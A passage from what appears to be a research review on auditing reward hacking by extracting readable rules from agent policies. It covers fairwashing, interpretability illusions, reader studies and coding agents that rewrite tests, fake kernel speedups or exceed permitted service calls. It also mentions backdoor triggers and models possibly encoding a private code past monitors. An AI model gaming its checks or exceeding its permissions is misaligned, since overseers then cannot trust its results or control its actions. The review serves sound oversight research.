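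The choice of features also mattered. The traffic tree had a depth of 10 with the grammar designed for traffic, but with the grammar designed for Snake it had a depth of 20, was slightly less accurate and was harder to interpret.

The tree can learn that emptying the bin onto a clean floor is a mistake only if a person labels the looping robot's emptying steps as bad, and someone who thinks emptying a bin is normal will not do so. Some reward hacks also have no single bad step to label. In Kangaroo, each punch at a monkey may be sensible, and the failure is that the kangaroo never climbs.

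Retraining also makes the tree part of the proxy reward, so the agent could learn a new kind of bad behaviour that the tree doesn't recognise. Carmel and Katz measured the improvement using the original definition of a mistake, so their figures would not include this new behaviour.

### Rules chosen to hide a flaw

The investigators in the next group of studies set out to make the rules misleading. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagine a company that uses an unfair model and has to explain its decisions to an auditor. The company fits a list of if-then rules that imitates the model but looks fairer than the model is. Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists with a low value of

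(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is one minus fidelity. Unfairness is the difference between two groups in how often the rules give a certain answer, such as "earns more than $50,000 a year". If β is zero, the search looks only for rules that imitate the model closely. A higher β favors rules that look fairer, even if they disagree with the model more often.

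They tested this on two data sets with models that treated groups unequally, one for predicting income and one for predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. They generated up to 600 rule lists for each and kept those with at most half of the model's unfairness. From these they chose the one with the highest fidelity:

| Prediction | Groups compared | Model's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Fidelity |
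|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | Black and white offenders | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

They also ranked the features by their influence on the predictions. Gender was second in the income model and last in the rule list. An auditor who read the rules would conclude that gender hardly mattered.

High fidelity doesn't prevent this because only a few answers have to change. In the income example, the gap between men and women has to shrink from 13 to 5.8 percentage points. If the two groups are the same size, changing the answer for 7.2 percent of the women is enough, which is 3.6 percent of all the answers. The rule list disagreed with the model on 9.2 percent of the answers, more than the change requires.

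LaundryML also works for explaining single decisions. With β at 0.9, it found, for each rejected woman tested in the income data, a rule list that agreed with the decision and showed no unfairness among similar people.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with four data sets, several types of model and four measures of fairness. Simple formulas that imitated the models showed less than half of the models' unfairness, with fidelity above 92, 96, 81 and 90 percent on the four data sets. Their fidelity and apparent fairness were similar for people they had not been fitted to, so an auditor would not expose the trick by testing them on new people. One formula agreed with the network it imitated on 95 percent of cases and with three other models on 93 to 95 percent, so it described those models about as well.

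### Comparing several copies

One way to respond to fairwashing is to examine many formulas that imitate the model instead of one. Aïvodji and colleagues calculated the range of unfairness among all formulas with a given fidelity to the model. If every faithful formula is about as unfair as the model, a company can't find a flattering one. If the range is wide, a single formula is weak evidence of whether the model is fair. The range was wider for predicting income than for predicting reoffending, and fairwashing had also been easier for income.

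Shamsabadi et al. (2022), in *Washing the Unwashable*, instead compare how well a copy matches the model within different groups of people. They found that the differences between groups were significantly larger for copies made to look fair than for honest ones. Their test also worked against someone who knew about it and tried to evade it.

However, *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an honest copy is imperfect and will match some groups better than others, so no test can rule out fairwashing completely. The paper studies explanations that state what would have changed a decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work, without mentioning that being a man would have been enough. Even auditors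 who could rerun the whole procedure struggled to distinguish such selected explanations from ordinary ones. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes an arms race between companies that fake compliance and auditors who try to detect it.

These studies concern classifiers that make decisions about people, and none extracted rules from an agent, so applying their results to reward hacking is an inference. It seems reasonable, because fidelity means the same thing in both cases and an exploit may account for only a few percent of an agent's actions. A researcher could also omit an exploit without meaning to, by extracting 20 trees and publishing the shortest, which may well leave out a rarely used rule.

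An auditor can extract several trees and look for rules that appear in only some of them. If half of the trees make the looping robot empty its bin onto a clean floor and the others make it move on, the auditor can run the network in that situation to see which it does. This fails if none of the recordings the trees learned from include the exploit, because the trees may then all agree and all be wrong.

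Comparing fidelity between groups would also reveal that the tidy copy of that robot doesn't always behave like the original. On the robot's own run, overall fidelity was 83 percent, but it was 100 percent when the floor was dirty and zero when it was clean. The difficulty is choosing the groups. Gender and race are obvious choices in a fairness audit, but somebody checking an unfamiliar agent has to think of separating dirty floors from clean ones.

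### Copies that fail outside the training conditions

A simplified model can also mislead if it was tested only on familiar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on strings of brackets such as "([ ])". The strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The network had to predict which closing bracket comes next, which requires finding the most recent bracket still open.

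A transformer's attention mechanism selects which earlier symbols to use for a prediction by comparing lists of numbers that represent the symbols. Friedman and colleagues simplified these lists either by keeping only the few directions in which they varied most or by grouping similar lists and replacing each with its group's average. They then ran the simplified network and counted how often it made the same prediction as the original.

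With only four directions, the simplified network agreed with the original almost 100 percent of the time on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Someone who studied the simplified version would have underestimated what the original had learned.

Another simplification, which forced the network to attend to a single earlier symbol at each step, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original well on new patterns but was slightly more accurate than the original on strings nested more deeply than those in training. A simplified copy can therefore match the original on some kinds of unfamiliar input but not others, and it can make the original look better or worse than it is.

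Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in somewhat larger transformers that predicted the next character of computer code. The networks were trained on Java, and their simplified versions matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for repeating a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on such names to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in the other languages. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

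They suggest two causes. The simplification was fitted to familiar data, so it may drop details that matter only on unfamiliar data. Some important features may also account for very little of the variation in the network's numbers, so a method that keeps the largest variation discards them even when it is fitted to suitable data. The experiments used small models and simplified one part at a time, so they don't show how large the gaps would be in bigger systems.

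*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) formally defines an explanation as a simpler model that answers certain questions about the original, so its accuracy depends on which questions are used to test it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes a similar point about safety checks. Even if researchers find no mechanism for deception in a simplified model, the original may still contain one.

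Applying this finding to extracted policies is again an inference, since Friedman and colleagues simplified a network's internals and did not fit rules to an agent's actions. But the same could happen in CoinRun. Until someone moves the coin, a tree that tests for the coin may choose the same actions as a network that relies on the wall.

The natural check is to measure fidelity in altered environments, such as the modified Atari games of HackAtari. The comparison should cover the actions of the tree and the network, not only their scores, because both could fail for different reasons. If the tree follows the coin while the network runs to the wall, the tree describes the wrong policy. If both run to the wall, the test supports the tree as a description of the network and also exposes the shortcut. Agreement in one altered environment doesn't guarantee agreement in the next, as the experiment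 with deeper brackets showed.

### Sampling where an exploit would pay

An auditor can also choose the states from which the rules are extracted. If an exploit occurs in one episode in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 ordinary episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If the auditor instead starts episodes in situations where cheating would be rewarded, and the exploit then occurs in one episode in ten, 29 episodes are enough for the same chance. The data used to build the tree would also contain many more examples of the exploit, so the tree would be less likely to leave it out.

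Kalra and Brown's cart-pole test worked much like this. The flaw was invisible when the cart started in its usual place, but showed up at once when it started at the edge of the track. But they chose that starting point because they already knew that the reward ignored the cart's position.

Without such a suspicion, an auditor could search for states where the network expects an unusually high return and start the episodes there. This might uncover exploits nobody had thought of, provided they earn a lot of proxy reward.

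## Studies of human readers

In most of the cases so far, the people who read the rules had also built the system. An auditor would usually have to read somebody else's policy, and few studies test how well people do that. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), of which only 16 included a user study. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that people call decision-tree policies easier to interpret, but that the work it reviews includes no human experiments to support this.

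### Working through a policy by hand

A policy is simulatable if a person can work out by hand what it will do. The 2025 benchmark by Kohler and colleagues uses two versions of this idea from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton: how hard it is to compute one action, and how hard it is to read the entire policy. In a balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves, a reader answers only ten questions to find the action for one state, but an auditor looking for an exploit needs to read all 1,023 questions in the tree.

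The experiments with trees mostly test single actions. Silva and colleagues gave 15 people a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network, all for cart-pole, and asked them to trace what each would do in five states. The participants finished significantly faster with the tree and the list, and rated both as more interpretable and usable. The network had been simplified to spare them some arithmetic, and when they saw the full version afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The study compared ratings and completion times but not the number of correct answers, so it shows that trees are less tedious to trace, but not how accurately people trace them.

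Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, measured how accurately people could predict a policy's behavior. They recruited 231 people online, who watched short clips of a simulated car on a highway and made four predictions about what it would do next. Participants then made the same predictions again with a description of the policy. Each group received either a decision tree, an if-else program, a text or a simplified text. People with the tree got significantly more predictions right than people with either text, by a little over one out of four. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, and those with little computer science experience predicted more accurately with the simplified text than with the tree.

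The trees in that study had a depth of at most four. VIPER's perfect Pong tree has 769 nodes, and nobody has shown that people can handle a tree of that size equally well. Participants also had a more favourable attitude if, before making their predictions, they saw a video of the car reaching the finish line rather than crashing, even though the same policy controlled the car in both videos.

Qian and Zhao asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to trace a Ms. Pac-Man tree, and Qian and colleagues ran a nearly identical study with 50 people for ReShap. Each participant worked out the tree's action in four states, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. A typical ReShap question gives "feature 2" as 6,909.615, "feature 4" as 2,007.798 and "feature 12" as 15,111.683, and can be answered just by comparing numbers. The paper charts the responses to each question but gives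 no overall accuracy.

The ReShap questions also don't seem to fit the tree in the same paper. The path in the paper's worked example compares features 13, 7 and 11 with 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08, but the questions use values in the thousands, which look more like those in Qian and Zhao's earlier tree. The two studies may have used the same material, so it is safer not to count them as independent.

When Kohler and colleagues evaluated INTERPRETER, they asked readers only for ratings. They showed 19 machine-learning practitioners four Pong policies, each from a different method. One was a set of polynomial equations, another was a long list of rules, and INTERPRETER's was a Python program. The practitioners rated each policy from 0 to 10 on qualities such as interpretability and trust, and INTERPRETER came first on every measure reported. But the instructions did not require them to read the policies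 carefully, as long as they understood the principle of each.

The question about trust was whether a reader could check that the policy chooses the right action for the right reasons. The equations and the rule list both used the position of the opponent's paddle, which is the basis of the Pong shortcut. The INTERPRETER program printed in the paper uses it too, though the raters may have seen a different program. Kohler and colleagues already knew about the shortcut and could have asked one more question to find out whether any of the 19 raters had noticed it.

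| Study | Readers | What they read | Ratings | Prediction of next action | Detection of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | 15 | tree, rule list and simplified network | yes | yes, but compared by time | no |
| Tambwekar and colleagues | 231 | tree, program or text | yes | yes | no |
| Qian and Zhao | 30 | tree | yes | yes | no |
| Qian and colleagues | 50 | tree | yes | yes | no |
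| Kohler and colleagues | 19 | program and three other formats | yes | no | no |

### Measuring readability without people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers use proxies instead. Ringer and Tokic count a tree's leaves, but say controlled user studies are still needed to find out whether shorter trees are easier to understand. The 2025 benchmark uses running time and program size as stand-ins for Lipton's two kinds of effort.

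Running time depends on the software as well as on the policy. In the INTERPRETER experiments, a decision took 79 microseconds on average when the tree ran as a Python program and 236 in a standard machine-learning library, though a person would find both versions about equally easy to trace. The benchmark therefore first converts every policy to plain Python. Kohler and colleagues found that, without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same score regardless of how many parameters they had.

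Kohler and colleagues checked their measures against older user studies of classifiers, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. Running time also ranks trees ahead of neural networks. Program size can reverse that order when the two have a similar number of parameters, and Kohler and colleagues note that Lipton had also argued that a compact network may be easier to understand than a very deep tree. This is fairly weak support for the measures, because a pair that can rank either type first would agree with almost any finding.

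Neither measure depends on whether the features mean anything to a person. A test on "feature 12" runs as fast as a test on the distance to a ghost. The measures also don't distinguish a policy that does the intended task from one that hacks its reward. The looping cleaning robot's program would be about as long and as fast if the robot emptied its bin when the bin was full instead of when the floor was clean.

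Another approach is to measure how well a language model can explain the program. Kohler and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Bashir, Bowling and Lelis to score a program by the language model's perplexity when it explains the policy. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about a text. Kohler and colleagues object that this method is too slow for large experiments.

The INTERPRETER paper raises the more serious problem that a language model may rely on what it learned about a game in training instead of on the program it is given. This could seriously undermine an audit. A model that has seen many descriptions of ordinary cleaning robots might fluently and confidently explain the emptying rule as routine maintenance.

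In ReShap, Qian and colleagues prompted a language model to translate a tree's decision into a reason specific to Ms. Pac-Man. The output was that feature 13 exceeded its threshold while features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This explanation was accurate, but it only restated the tree's conditions and gave no reason in terms of the game.

### Recognising an agent's goal

A person who can predict an agent's next action may still not know what the agent is trying to achieve. Towers and colleagues tested this second kind of understanding. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents on different rewards:

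- "Eat dots" earned a point for every dot.
- "Eat energy pills and ghosts" earned a point for every energy pill and every ghost eaten while it was blue.
- "Survive" earned half a point for every step it stayed alive.
- "Lose a life" lost half a point for every step it stayed alive.

They then recruited 100 people online. Each question showed a moment in the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and the participant chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Participants answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

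| Explanation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description in words of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map of the parts of the screen that most affect the next action | 22.5% |

Participants did significantly better than guessing for every goal only with the video, and even then their accuracy ranged from 40.5 percent for "eat dots" to 69.3 percent for "eat energy pills and ghosts". The reward forecast ranked second because of a single goal. Participants recognised "lose a life" from it 50.5 percent of the time, probably because no other agent expected negative rewards, but their accuracy on the other three goals was close to chance. The best participant answered nine of the 16 questions correctly, and the worst answered one.

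Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. With the video, "very confident" answers were right 60 percent of the time and "unconfident" ones 31 percent. With the description of the next action, participants were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only about 28 percent of these were right. The 48 "very confident" answers were the least accurate, at 21 percent. Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, how well each explanation helped them understand the agent's goal. The video scored 3.56 and the description of the next action scored 3.50, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. INTERPRETER's high ratings are therefore weak evidence that its readers understood the policy.

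The study has some weaknesses. Several participants said the survey or the explanations were confusing, the study had no attention checks after the introductory questions, and the agents did not always play well.

None of the four explanations was an extracted tree or program, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how well people would do with rules. Like the two explanations that did worst, a tree gives the next action but not its consequences. However, it covers every state instead of one, so a patient reader could combine the rules and work out where they lead. An audit is harder than this test in one important way, because an auditor has to think of the exploit, while here the right answer was always among four options on the screen.

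Of the four goals, "lose a life" is the closest to something nobody would want a policy to do. Even with the video, participants recognised it in only 45 of 100 cases. They mistook it for "eat energy pills and ghosts" in 28 cases and for "survive" in 21. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is acting sensibly. When given the description of the next action, participants chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, although each was correct in 100 cases. But they chose "eat energy pills and ghosts", which is also a sensible goal, only 59 times, so the evidence for this bias is thin. If the bias exists, auditors may tend to find innocent explanations for strange rules.

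Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *GANterfactual-RL* with counterfactual images, which show how a game state would have to change for the agent to act differently. Their 81 participants had to identify the objects that mattered most to each of three Pacman agents trained on different rewards. People who saw the best of these images scored an average of 1.65 out of 3, and people who saw none scored 0.80. But the images did not make participants better at choosing which agent would earn more points or survive longer.

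Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. For example, people often assume the agent that survives longest will score the most, but an aggressive agent can earn more by hunting blue ghosts. Readers of extracted rules have the same difficulty, as with the looping robot's emptying rule.

### Looking for an exploit

No published study appears to have given people an extracted policy and asked them to find an exploit they had not been told about. A few similar studies used other kinds of explanation. Huber and colleagues describe an experiment by Olson and colleagues in which counterfactual images helped people distinguish a normal Space Invaders agent from one that could not see the laser cannon at the bottom of the screen. In *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022), participants reported abnormal behaviour after using an explanation system called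 LangXRL. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils policies into decision trees, but its participants read explanations in ordinary language, judged whether these were reasonable, and predicted the agent's next move.

In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), look-ahead trees helped experts find some flaws in an agent that plans ahead. The agent builds a new tree for every decision. Unlike a tree extracted from a policy, a look-ahead tree includes the effects the agent predicted, along with the actions it considered and the value it placed on the results.

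An experiment that filled the gap could work like this:

1. Train policies on several tasks so that half of them hack their reward and half do not, and extract a tree from each.
2. Run the trees to confirm that those extracted from hacking policies still hack the reward.
3. Give each reader one tree, a description of the task and a statement of what the designers want, without revealing whether the policy has a flaw.
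4. Ask whether the policy fails the designers' goal and, if so, how and in which states. Count an exploit as found only if the reader describes it correctly.
5. Give other readers a video of the agent, or the video and the tree together, with the same time limit.

The honest policies in a study show how often readers raise false alarms. Suppose readers flag 80 percent of hacking policies and 20 percent of honest ones. If one policy in 20 hacks its reward, only about one in six flagged policies would be hacking.

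The video groups would show whether rules add anything to watching the agent. Rules probably add little in a case like Kangaroo, where anybody can see that the agent never climbs. The experiment should therefore include exploits too rare to appear in a short video. It should also compare exploits that show up as a strange rule with those that show up only as a missing one, since the case reports suggest a missing rule is harder to notice.

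Such a study would need many more readers than most existing ones. It would need about 93 readers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50 and 70 percent.

Some readers should also receive trees that were extracted from reward-hacking networks but omit the exploit. The researchers could then count how many of these readers declare the network safe.

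## Language-model agents

The readers in these studies examined policies that drive cars, balance poles and play Atari games. Researchers now discuss reward hacking mostly in language models, especially agents, which are models that read a task, write code, run commands and read the results until they decide they have finished.

### Code that passes the tests

Developers often reward a coding agent for passing automatic tests, which are a proxy for working code. If the tests run a sorting function on three lists, an agent can pass by storing the three sorted lists inside the function, or by rewriting the tests. Wang and colleagues put test rewriting at the severe end of a four-level scale. At the mild end, models write longer or more flattering answers because these tend to score well. In between, they invent reasoning to justify a guessed answer, or exploit weaknesses in the model that grades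 them.

Agents can also exploit evaluations that aren't part of their training. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this cheating. The benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025) tests coding agents for such behaviour. In its tests, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code explicitly hacked their reward, and Google's Gemini CLI also misbehaved.

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes an agent that had to speed up part of a neural network's calculation. The agent wrote a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The kernel appeared to run 104.89 times faster than the standard version in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, but it was reading garbage from memory. It passed Wafer's checks until the company added a determinism guard, which requires the same input to always give the same output.

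*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* looks for such cases on a larger scale. Agents built on three frontier models revised code to improve its score on an easily computed metric, and a held-out set of realistic tasks tested whether the code had really improved.

### Why TREPAN and VIPER do not carry over

Like any other agent, a language-model agent has a policy. The state is everything it has read and written so far, and the action is the next message or command. But each step of tree extraction is difficult to apply to this policy.

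TREPAN and VIPER start from a fixed list of features, and a transcript doesn't come with one. Using individual words as features doesn't help much, because "delete the test" and "do not delete the test" contain nearly the same words. TREPAN would also generate extra examples by drawing each word separately, which produces gibberish.

Each leaf of a tree holds one action from a short list. Atari games have at most 18 actions, but a language model builds its action out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token actions. VIPER's weight for a state depends on the worst or the least likely action available there. Nobody could search that many actions for the worst one, and the least likely would always be a string of nonsense, so the weight would not show which states matter.

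VIPER then has to run the tree in place of the teacher to find out which states the tree's mistakes lead to. A tree with "fix the bug" at a leaf can't run, because somebody still has to write the fix. Transcripts also rarely repeat, so there may be only one example of a situation.

The right action can depend on something much earlier in the transcript. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) gives the example of a user who withdraws permission to use an external service and later restores it for public data only. An agent that resumes its earlier work may send restricted data to the service, even if it completes the task correctly. Koul and colleagues could compress the memory of a small recurrent network into a few states, but a language model can look back at any part of a long transcript.

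Even fidelity is hard to define. Two agents can fix the same bug with different code, and a model that picks its words partly at random often gives different answers to the same prompt.

In a cruder version, an auditor could have another model label each step of many transcripts with features such as "the tests have just failed" and actions such as "edit the program" or "edit the tests", and then fit a tree to the labels. A rule like "if the tests have failed three times, edit the tests" would be as revealing as the looping robot's emptying rule. But the auditor would first have to think of "edit the tests" as a category, and could then find the exploit by searching the transcripts for edited tests. The tree would add only the conditions under which the exploit happens. Wafer's kernel would appear in the tree as "write code", which would not reveal the exploit.

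### Rules for parts of a transformer

Other researchers extract rules from inside the model. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that express a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. One feature might respond to Canadian cities.

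Their rules describe attention heads, the components that select which earlier words to use. Each rule predicts when a feature in a head's output switches on, given the features in its input. The simplest type is a skip-gram, in which one item follows another with anything in between, such as "If" and later "then". To find the rules for one output feature, the researchers:

1. pick the 100 input features that would raise it most if the head attended to them;
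2. pick, for each of these, the 100 features of the current word that most draw the head's attention to it, which gives 10,000 pairs;
3. rank the pairs, either by the model's weights or by their effect on a small amount of text;
4. keep the top pairs, and predict that the output feature is on whenever at least one of them matches.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, although the descriptions got worse in the model's higher layers. The test was also fairly easy because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that didn't activate it at all, leaving out weak activations. The researchers sampled 100 features from each of the model's 144 heads, so at 100 rules per feature, the sample alone would need about 1.4 million rules.

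Many features also have exceptions. One feature seems to respond to the ends of web addresses, but the word "twitter" earlier in the text suppresses it. Someone who looks only at texts that activate the feature won't discover this, just as a reader can easily overlook a rule missing from the Seaquest program. To confirm that such exceptions were real, Friedman and colleagues inserted the suppressing word into texts that normally activated the feature, and the activation fell further with each copy. It is less clear how common exceptions are, because different parts of the paper say that over a quarter, over a third or a majority of features have one.

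The researchers did not test the rules on reward hacking. The rules also give the conditions only for an internal feature, so someone would still have to work out how thousands of features combine into a decision to edit a test file.

Even a tiny network can be too hard to understand fully. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that Hilton's group believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The group put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed. An auditor may not need to understand an agent fully, but the agents that Shen trained have about four billion parameters.

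### Rubrics in place of reward models

Developers also train language models on rewards learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. As with tree-shaped rewards, the reward could be easier to read than the policy. Several groups therefore turn the preference data into a rubric, a list of plain-language criteria that a second language model, the judge, uses to compare or score answers.

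*Auto-Rubric* (2025) derives detailed criteria from individual comparisons and then compresses them into a small core set. *OpenRubrics* (2025) generates two kinds of criteria, hard rules taken from the user's request and broader principles such as sound reasoning. *CDRRM* (2026) writes factual profiles of the preferred and rejected answers, then bases the criteria on the differences between them. *OpenRubrics* and *CDRRM* both discard rubrics inconsistent with the human choice.

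This filter keeps criteria that reflect people's bad habits as well as their good ones. If people tend to choose longer answers, a criterion that rewards length will pass. A reader would notice the bias in "longer answers are better", but the same preference could be worded as "the answer is thorough and detailed", which looks harmless.

Most of these rubrics are designed to reproduce people's choices, but a rubric that explains an existing reward model would have to reproduce that model's choices. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) measures how closely its rubric-based reward matches a range of neural reward models when they rank the same answers. For the language models Gemma and Qwen, it agreed with the neural reward models about as well as they agreed with one another. For GPT-OSS, the rank correlation was only 0.35 to 0.45, where 1 would mean an identical order. The paper cautions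 that closer agreement is not always better, because neural reward models can reward flattery. This is a good argument when the rubric will replace the neural reward, but an auditor who wants to know what the neural reward taught a model needs a rubric that reproduces any preference for flattery.

A judge can misapply even a perfectly clear criterion. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for college advice that uses the letter p at least 15 times. One answer contains 16 and the other 13. Two systems, ReVeR and Rubric-ARM, wrote nearly the same rule. ReVeR counted the letters with a program and preferred the first answer in all six runs. Rubric-ARM had its judge read the answers and preferred the second every time. A model trained on Rubric-ARM's verdicts could learn to ignore the rule, and reading the rubric would not reveal this.

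The same paper concludes that a rubric's quality, its agreement with preferences and its usefulness in training need to be measured separately. *PReMISE* (2026) proposes an audit that also covers reliability and resistance to manipulation. By its standards, a rubric with 20 criteria fails if the criteria apply to only 3 percent of prompts or all measure much the same thing. These checks are sensible, but they do not measure whether a reader of the rubric can foresee how a model will exploit it.

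### Readable programs that exploited their evaluators

Extraction is unnecessary when a language model writes the program that performs the task, since people can read exactly what runs. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced such a system, the AI CUDA Engineer. Language models wrote kernels in CUDA, a programming language for graphics chips, and an evolutionary search repeatedly selected and recombined the fastest. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's.

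Some of these results were false. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes a statement in which the company admitted that its system had cheated. The system had exploited the evaluation code's handling of memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. It had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, strengthened the evaluation and began revising its paper.

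Outsiders discovered the problem. A copy of the statement on a web page titled *AI CUDA Engineer* thanks readers such as X user @main_horse for testing the kernels. The newsletter Import AI (2025) also credits a user who examined some of the kernels. These accounts don't establish whether the first clue came from reading the code or running it.

Anyone who knows CUDA could read the kernels, but the exploit still got into the company's published results. One reason may be that the weakness was in the evaluation code, so a reader would have to know how the evaluator handled memory to see why a line in a kernel mattered. A reader of the looping robot's rules likewise has to know where the dirt goes. Publishing the kernels still helped, because outsiders could test them, which a table of speedups alone would not have allowed.

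The size of the speedups also gave people a reason to investigate. Wafer put a question mark after "104x" in the title of its report. An exploit that made a kernel appear 5 percent faster would arouse much less suspicion and would be harder to find among the many kernels that really were 5 percent faster. Both companies responded by improving their automatic checks, which suggests that they did not want to rely on people to read every kernel.

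### Test beds with planted shortcuts

A fair test of rule extraction needs policies whose exploits are known in advance. Shen's test bed, published in November 2026, could supply them for language-model agents. Each of its more than 800 tasks must allow the agent to reach the basic goal without breaking the stated requirements, but some way of breaking them must earn more reward than any way of meeting them.

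Suppose an agent earns one point per finished job. It can do four jobs on its own machine and one more with each call to a paid service. It has permission for six calls, but the service would accept 12. The most it can earn within the rules is 10 points, and by ignoring the limit it can earn 16. Shen certifies such a gap by running the shortcut and checking that

best reward within the rules ≤ U < reward from the shortcut

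where U is a proven upper limit. In the example U is 10, so any run that exceeds the allowance and earns more than 10 points is a certified profitable violation. A run that makes seven calls but finishes only nine jobs breaks the rule without profiting from it.

Shen trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on these tasks. After 128 training updates, the model committed certified profitable violations in 97.9 percent of attempts at one task, even when only a quarter of the training tasks contained a profitable shortcut. The extra work it did in that task was real but unauthorised. In a software-repair task, the agent's reported score rose almost to the maximum while the amount of actual repair fell.

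Shen also trained agents with a penalty for any violation during a run. The penalty makes obedience the best strategy only if it exceeds the gain from the shortcut, which is six points in the example above. On 32 new tasks in which the required evidence changed along the way, both these agents and agents trained on the task reward alone did all the real work, but those trained with the penalty finished without a violation 89.1 percent of the time, compared with 53.1 percent for the others.

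The test bed removes several of the obstacles to fitting a tree, because its agents act through a set of tools and it tracks named quantities such as the calls made so far, the current version of a document and any earlier invalid publication. Researchers could use the tracked quantities as features, extract one tree from an agent trained on the task reward and another from an agent trained with the penalty, and ask readers which agent breaks the rules. The test bed also has versions of a task in which the agent has wider permission and the same calls are allowed, which would show how often readers accuse an honest agent.

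Success there would be only weak evidence that the method can detect unfamiliar exploits, because the designer planted the shortcuts and the feature list already includes the quantities that reveal them. A list written for the CUDA Engineer would probably not have included the evaluator's handling of memory. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* raises a related doubt about ImpossibleBench, which gives models contradictory coding tasks to see whether they cheat. It argues that such artificial tests may measure the wrong thing, because they test whether a model can exploit a bad specification.

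### Translating activity into text

Interpretability researchers have become less confident that they can explain neural networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by dividing them into components and describing how these interact. The team now prefers work that can improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into text has gone well enough that Anthropic uses it to monitor its deployed models. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar move away from full reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

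*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one method for translating a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally, into words. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. The method helped diagnose problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In a test on a deliberately misaligned model, auditing agents equipped with the method did better than the baselines.

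Accurate recovery is a kind of fidelity and has a similar weakness. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which words don't mean what a reader would expect, and nothing in the training explicitly prevents this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. A translation also covers only one moment in one transcript, so an auditor can find an exploit this way only by looking at a run in which it occurs, or in which the model at least considers it. An extracted tree, by contrast, gives an action for every state, including states that never came up in testing.

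Some researchers still try to interpret the network itself. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of models before and after additional training that gave them hidden behaviours, such as a response to a secret trigger. The neurons that changed helped an auditor find the behaviour. Researchers could try the same comparison on Shen's model before and after it learned to exceed its allowance, since they would know what the auditor should find.
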